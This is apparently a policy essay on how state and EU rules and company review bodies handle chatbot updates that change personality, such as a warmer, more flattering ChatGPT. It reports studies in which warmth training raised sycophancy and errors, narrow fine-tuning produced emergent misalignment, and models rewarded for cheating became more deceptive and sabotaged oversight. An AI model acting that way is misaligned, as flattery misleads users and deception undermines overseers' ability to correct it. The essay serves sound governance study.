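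Like California's law, New York's amended act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Its definition of catastrophic risk also has the same exclusions, such as information that the public can easily find elsewhere, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The warmer chatbot would therefore be treated the same way in New York as in California, unless New York's officials read "substantially modified" more broadly.

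### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, which in practice means the most powerful models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, as Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that departed from the Code could still argue that it met its duties in another way.

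Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before first putting a model on the EU market, and send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the model's risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the full process as applying ahead of a "significant update". This requirement is the closest that any rule for frontier models comes to a compulsory review of an update before release.

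The Code also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has gone through the full process. The developer compares the two on quick benchmarks, and must not know of any difference in their abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk. Most routine updates would probably qualify. Signatories don't have to publish a summary of the report for such a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so outsiders might never see the comparison.

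The tester has a better argument under the Code than under SB 53. The Code's examples of changes that might require a new report include material changes in a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and flattery is a propensity. OpenAI's own examples omit propensities, so staff who followed its Frontier Governance Framework could overlook a change in the model's character that they should consider under the Code.

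Even so, the warmer chatbot probably wouldn't need a new report, because one is required only if the change also affects a systemic risk. The closest such risk is harmful manipulation, which the Code limits to strategic distortion aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. As under OpenAI's framework, flattery without a strategic purpose probably doesn't count.

The EU's rules might apply later, if the chatbot hurt someone. Signatories must report serious incidents, which can include one person's death or serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. Under California's SB 53, a single death is reportable only if it results from a loss of control over the model, or from someone stealing or tampering with it. If a death were linked to a flattering chatbot, the EU's rules could require the developer to report it and update its Model Report, even if SB 53 didn't require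 a report.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. It exempts chatbots that only do certain jobs, such as customer service. The law could plausibly cover ChatGPT, since many people confide in it, though OpenAI might dispute that.

SB 243 imposes several duties on chatbot operators, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarises. Operators must have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. These duties apply to every version of a chatbot, so an update that made it ignore suicidal users could put its operator in breach.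 However, SB 243 doesn't specifically require operators to check an update before releasing it, and it has no rule against bad financial advice.

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires operators to assess the risks to minors before offering a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. A California Legislature summary describes this requirement in the June version of the bill, and *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the signed law keeps it. Operators must also submit to independent child safety audits.

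The assessment under SB 1119 covers the chatbot's design, configuration and operation, not just the model. A system prompt is arguably part of the configuration, so rewriting it to make a chatbot much warmer with teenagers could require an assessment even if the model hadn't changed.

The man with the restaurant plan is an adult, so the law isn't meant for him. He might benefit anyway, because *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. But those protections concern harms to children, which probably don't include praise for a restaurant investment.

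### The attorneys general's suits

State attorneys general have mostly relied on older laws that don't mention AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The state claims that OpenAI broke its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC, a privacy group. PPC Land reported that the complaint cites the flattering April 2025 version of GPT-4o and describes sycophancy as a designed feature.

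The eight states that sued in October 2026 similarly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. These claims concern what the product did to people and what the company told them about it, and none depends on whether the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed a particular version. A court might still consider how OpenAI tested an update when deciding whether the company took reasonable care. That gives developers some reason to review changes of tone, though no rule specifies how they should do so.

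More suits could follow. The New York-led subpoena of June 2026 came from 42 states and also demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. Six months earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and other companies to demand more rigorous testing of their chatbots (ConsumerAffairs, *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). A letter can't compel a company to test an update, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that it wasn't warned.

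A consumer protection case over the man's lost savings would require proof of more than bad advice. A state might argue, for example, that the company advertised honest guidance while knowingly training the chatbot to please users. The tester's note would be useful evidence of what the company knew, but only after the man had lost his money.

### Who can safely report a concern?

SB 53's whistleblower rules would do little to protect the tester. They apply to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests for bioweapons knowledge would probably qualify, but a specialist in tone probably wouldn't. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

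SB 53 protects covered employees who report a concern only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with the power to act, but not reports to journalists.

Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. For example, if an employee shows that making a report contributed to their demotion, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

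The tester would have the best chance of protection if the company had broken a commitment. If its SB 53 framework committed it to testing every update and staff skipped the test, the company would have violated the law even if the new tone was harmless. A covered employee could report that violation under SB 53. Other employees could rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an older statute that protects people who report violations of the law more generally. SB 53 does not protect a complaint that the chatbot is too flattering if no rule was broken.

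### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws but does not appear to have overridden these. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself. Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026, The Next Web reported. In late September, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

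Illinois has adopted a framework similar to SB 53, and two new California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a national law could remove or replace its duty to report on modified models. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects a chance to pass one in early 2027, when the new Congress arrives. Anthropic's proposed federal law would require developers to update their system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model, and would leave Congress to define that term, which California did not do.

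## Should the bodies that review severe risks also review personality changes?

The bodies that review severe risks probably shouldn't review each personality change individually. It would make more sense for a separate reviewer with the power to delay a release to do that, and for the severe-risk body to review only updates that may have weakened a safeguard or made a model more deceptive. Few people appear to have argued publicly for or against this exact arrangement. The closest disputes are about what belongs in a safety framework and how Meta reviews changes to its apps.

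### What warmth training does to a model

The case for more review rests on the factual claim that a change in a chatbot's manner can do harm while its capability scores stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten answers and compared it with its original version.

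The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

The effect was larger when users were sad or mistaken. When users mentioned feeling down along with their question, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When they suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

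Standard tests would mostly have missed this. The warm models did about as well as before in mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points in general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Putting the same warmth instructions in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

To check that warmth caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 percentage points and fell by as much as 13.

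Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and in one version they left the answers' tone unchanged. Training on that neutral version often did as much damage as training on the warm one. For example, both lowered a small Llama model's truthfulness score by 9 points. They mainly blame the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions.

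But by their own figures, warmth is still partly to blame. Using training data that matched the tests, they compared a version of each model that was warm about everything with one that adapted its tone to the subject. The uniformly warm version scored lower on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, in all three models (27% against 42% for Llama, for example).

A reviewer doesn't need to settle whether the warmth or the data caused the errors, because either way, researchers who set out to change a model's manner got a less reliable model. A severe-risk body would care more about whether warmth also weakens refusals, but the evidence on this conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect, while *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training made models less safe.

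### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a more alarming side effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

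Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, misbehave more broadly.

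This is uncomfortably similar to training on user approval. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that endorse bad plans, the developer rewards some bad advice. But OpenAI's accounts of the flattering GPT-4o describe a model that was too agreeable but had no malicious aims, so a modest amount of bad advice evidently doesn't always produce such aims.

Later experiments also show that the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 points, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, which anyone can download. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Frontier models are probably that large too, so the low overall rate is not very reassuring. More encouragingly, in five of the seven training runs that went wrong, the researchers could have avoided the problem by stopping earlier,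 while keeping at least 90% of the skill they were teaching.

The training data in these experiments was also unusual. Wang and colleagues found that human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Wang and colleagues also needed only 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

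### From the laboratory to a commercial update

Developers therefore can't assume that training changes only the intended trait. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a commercial update goes wrong, because the researchers mostly trained on one kind of data, while OpenAI combines many reward signals and tests several candidates before choosing one. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have better methods, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. But Ibrahim's team used ordinary conversations, and a companion app might train on much more emotional ones.

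Comparisons of deployed chatbots avoid this problem, though they can't isolate a cause. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. On the ChatGPT website, bad behaviour such as feeding a delusion or raising the emotional stakes was about three times as common per turn with GPT-4o as with GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn.

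The researchers also compared GPT-5 with itself over time, using OpenAI's interface for software developers. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name had not changed. OpenAI's October 3 update for users in distress may explain some of the difference. If so, the silent update considerably improved the model.

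Smaller shifts are harder to interpret. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports chatbots' repeated ratings of the same presidential actions before the November midterms. Over 25 days, the ratings from Gemini and several Claude settings moved by about half a point on average, somewhat less than the usual difference between two companies' chatbots on the same day. Model updates may have caused the movement, but so may changes in the news, since the chatbots could search the web.

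### The case for wider review

The most obvious argument for reviewing personality changes is the number of users they affect. Suppose one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users asks it about a serious decision each week. If an update raised the error rate on those questions by 7 percentage points, roughly the average increase in the warmth experiment, about 63,000 more people a week would get a bad answer.

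It is uncertain how many of them would act differently as a result. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that even chatbots made deliberately more sycophantic did not polarise people's choices. The man with the restaurant plan might have invested anyway. Scale is also not enough by itself, since almost any change to ChatGPT affects millions of people. It is a good reason for someone to review an update carefully, but a weaker reason to involve a body that exists to prevent mass casualties.

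A product team could also miss gradual drift. If it only compares this week's version with last week's, it might approve twenty updates that together make a chatbot much more flattering. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* again provides the best evidence against this worry. It found no significant rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024, which makes a steady increase across the industry less likely. However, the study plots each model at its release date, so it might not reveal a model that changed afterwards under the same name.

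A body outside the product team also has less to gain from a launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said of the company's product managers and engineers that risk is "not what they are primarily evaluated on" (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). The same incentives presumably exist at a company that wants more people to use its chatbot every day.

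But the existing severe-risk bodies are only partly independent of company leadership. Someone who cares most about independence should therefore probably prefer a board committee or outsiders with real access.

The best reason to involve severe-risk bodies is that a change in behaviour can be a severe risk in its own right. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues let models cheat on real coding tasks. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. A severe-risk body would want to know if an update had done this, even if the model's capabilities were unchanged.

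It might not find out under current procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework only 10% on how it updates its risk models with risks discovered after release. Still, this argument applies only to a narrow set of updates. Staff could test every new version for deception and sabotage, and refer only the bad results to the review body.

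### The case against

Updates are frequent. If a company shipped three a week and its severe-risk body spent half a day on each, the members would spend 78 working days a year on reviews, about a third of their time. Most of these reviews would find little of interest. This is a strong objection to holding a hearing for every update, but not to automated tests, which can run overnight.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that reviewing personality changes would take senior experts' attention away from severe risks. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether it could rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It would have been a mistake to put four changes of tone on the Safety Advisory Group's agenda that same week. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping persuasion from its framework in 2025. A rich company can hire more reviewers, but that doesn't give its most senior experts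 more time.

Expertise is also a problem, because someone who can judge whether a model would help a novice grow a virus has no special insight into what constant reassurance does to a lonely person. Judging chatbot behaviour is hard even for people who prepare for it. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade every conversation, and the assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated only moderately, at 0.41. A severe-risk body could consult clinicians, just as the Safety Advisory Group can ask for outside laboratory studies. But if it had to rely on other people's judgement in nearly every case, those people might as well make the decision.

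Finally, review can delay improvements. If approval had delayed GPT-5's better treatment of distressed users by a month, vulnerable people would have spent another month with the worse version. Exceptions for emergencies would help, as they would for prompt edits. But they shouldn't cover every change a product team calls a safety fix, because a change meant to make a chatbot less flattering could also make it cold to people who need help.

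### Sorting updates, and what happened at Meta

Most of these objections weaken if only a few updates get a full review. Someone then has to choose which ones, and Meta has tried this on a very large scale.

Human assessors used to approve product changes before they reached Meta's users. According to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually respond at once with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would review a project only in some cases, such as when it involved a new kind of risk or the team asked for their opinion.

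Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told the reporters that a company needs AI to be both fast and careful, "because humans can only do so much", though she also wanted human checks. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argued that AI isn't suited to reviewing risks at all.

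In October 2025, The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reported that Meta had cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation while automating most manual assessments. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer, wrote the following March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company does tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI makes the first pass in most cases, he wrote, and experts check its work and concentrate on the hardest problems. He called the results clear but gave no figures for how many risks the system misses, so other companies can't judge from Meta's experience whether sorting reviews this way is safe.

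The people who want to launch an update also describe it for review, which is a likely weak point. OpenAI's staff underestimated the risk of the flattering GPT-4o update, so even honest answers to a questionnaire would probably have put it in the low-risk group.

Chatbot developers could avoid this by sorting updates according to measured changes in behaviour. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing AI systems, offers a simple statistic:

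D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a test request, and g is the kind of action the system takes, such as answering, refusing or passing the user to a person. D is the share of test requests on which the two versions take different kinds of action. If the old version refuses 90 of 1,000 test requests and the new one answers 30 of those but changes nothing else, D is 3%, and staff know which 30 to read.

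The warmer chatbot would score zero on the restaurant question, because both versions answer it. *RADE* acknowledges this limit and recommends also scoring the content of answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for each category of risk, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. It is meant for businesses that build products on other companies' models, but a developer could do the same.

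An experiment by a Stanford lecturer supports scoring each kind of behaviour separately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew, but with reasoning on, it looked normal even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. Staff who sort updates by test results would therefore need to test both settings, since many chatbots offer quick answers as well as slower ones.

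Developers would still class some harmful updates as low-risk. A developer could estimate how many by giving a random sample of those updates a full review. If it classed 100 updates a year as low-risk, reviewed 20 of them and found two that it should have stopped, it could expect about eight more among the other 80.

### A separate behaviour board

A company could also set up a second body to review personality changes. Its members might include clinicians, researchers who study persuasion, and specialists in tone like those who thought something was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The closest existing examples are Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council and OpenAI's council on well-being, but both mainly give advice.

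A behaviour board would need some power to be useful. For example, it could delay an update for two working days while staff test a concern. After that, the chief executive could overrule the board only in writing. The delay would be short enough to allow frequent releases, and the written decision would record who had accepted the risk.

The main danger is that an update could create a risk that neither body addresses. Suppose a warmer version of Astra refused slightly fewer requests for help with cyberattacks. The behaviour board might regard this as a security matter, while the Safety Advisory Group might never hear of it. A simple rule would help, such as sending the severe-risk body any update that lowers refusals or raises deception by more than a set amount.

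### Reviewing the total change

Periodic review is a natural way to catch gradual changes in a chatbot's personality. Suppose a chatbot endorses 20% of reckless plans, and each weekly update adds one percentage point. To detect the rise from 20% to 21% reliably, staff would need about 25,000 graded answers from each version, which is a lot for a minor release. After 26 weeks the rate would be 46%, and about 50 answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference. A company can therefore find a slow change with much less grading if it compares its chatbot with a fixed reference version twice a year.

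Anthropic already issues its Risk Reports on a schedule, but they cover only catastrophic risk. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to safety frameworks, notes that Anthropic announced the schedule without saying that it had dropped the old capability trigger.

With periodic review, people use an updated chatbot before it is reviewed, and a developer can release and withdraw a short-lived update between reviews. Periodic review is therefore useful alongside checks before release, but a poor substitute for them.

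Reviewers also need to know which version they are judging, since a chatbot's name can stay the same while its behaviour changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that safety evaluations assume a verifiable link between the model tested and the one people use, and proposes a three-part behavioural trigger for when a company must disclose a change. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as on the ChatGPT website, so a review should test the product that ordinary people use.

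### Approving changes in advance

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem. The manufacturer of an AI system that detects disease in scans may want to retrain it regularly. Requiring a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time would discourage improvements, but ignoring the changes could hurt patients. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a manufacturer can include planned changes in its original application and, if the agency accepts the plan, make them without applying again.

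*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update of this kind, to a system called Fibresolve that helps diagnose a lung disease. A similar plan for a chatbot's tone might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Fibresolve | A warmer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Specified kinds of modification to the diagnostic model | Friendlier wording, but no change in how often the chatbot questions a risky plan |
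| Methods | Retraining, then tests on patients whose data played no part in training | The same questions to the old and new versions, including some from sad or mistaken users |
| Standard to meet | The accuracy targets set for the original device, and no worse results for subgroups of patients | No more reckless plans endorsed and no fewer dangerous requests refused |

For a chatbot developer, the behaviour board could approve the plan once a year, and product staff could then release any update that stayed within it. This would answer the objection about delay better than the other designs. The severe-risk body would need to see only the part of the plan on refusals and deception.

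The comparison is limited because doctors can eventually find out whether a patient has a lung disease, while reasonable people disagree about how encouraging a chatbot should be. The FDA is also an outside regulator that can keep a device off the market, whereas a company's own board would be approving its colleagues' plan. Even in medicine, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

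The plan would have to be fairly detailed. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined in its original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define them, and treats the FDA's approach as the most developed model. The plan should mention system prompts explicitly, because existing change-control rules are often unclear about them, as *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes.

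Researchers have only begun to adapt the idea to language models. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a method in which a developer declares which kinds of input an update should affect, then tests whether the model's behaviour has also changed elsewhere. The method would suit an update that corrects facts about tax law, since answers about cooking should stay the same. It suits a change of tone less well, because a warmer chatbot answers almost everything a little differently. For tone, the developer would have to declare which aspects of an answer must not change, such as its facts or its assessment of a business plan.

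Written standards also cover only what someone thought of beforehand. A tester with a qualitative concern has often noticed something that nobody put in the plan, and an update could meet every written standard and still be bad for people. The plan could allow for this by letting any expert tester take an update off the approved route for a day or two to write and run the missing test.
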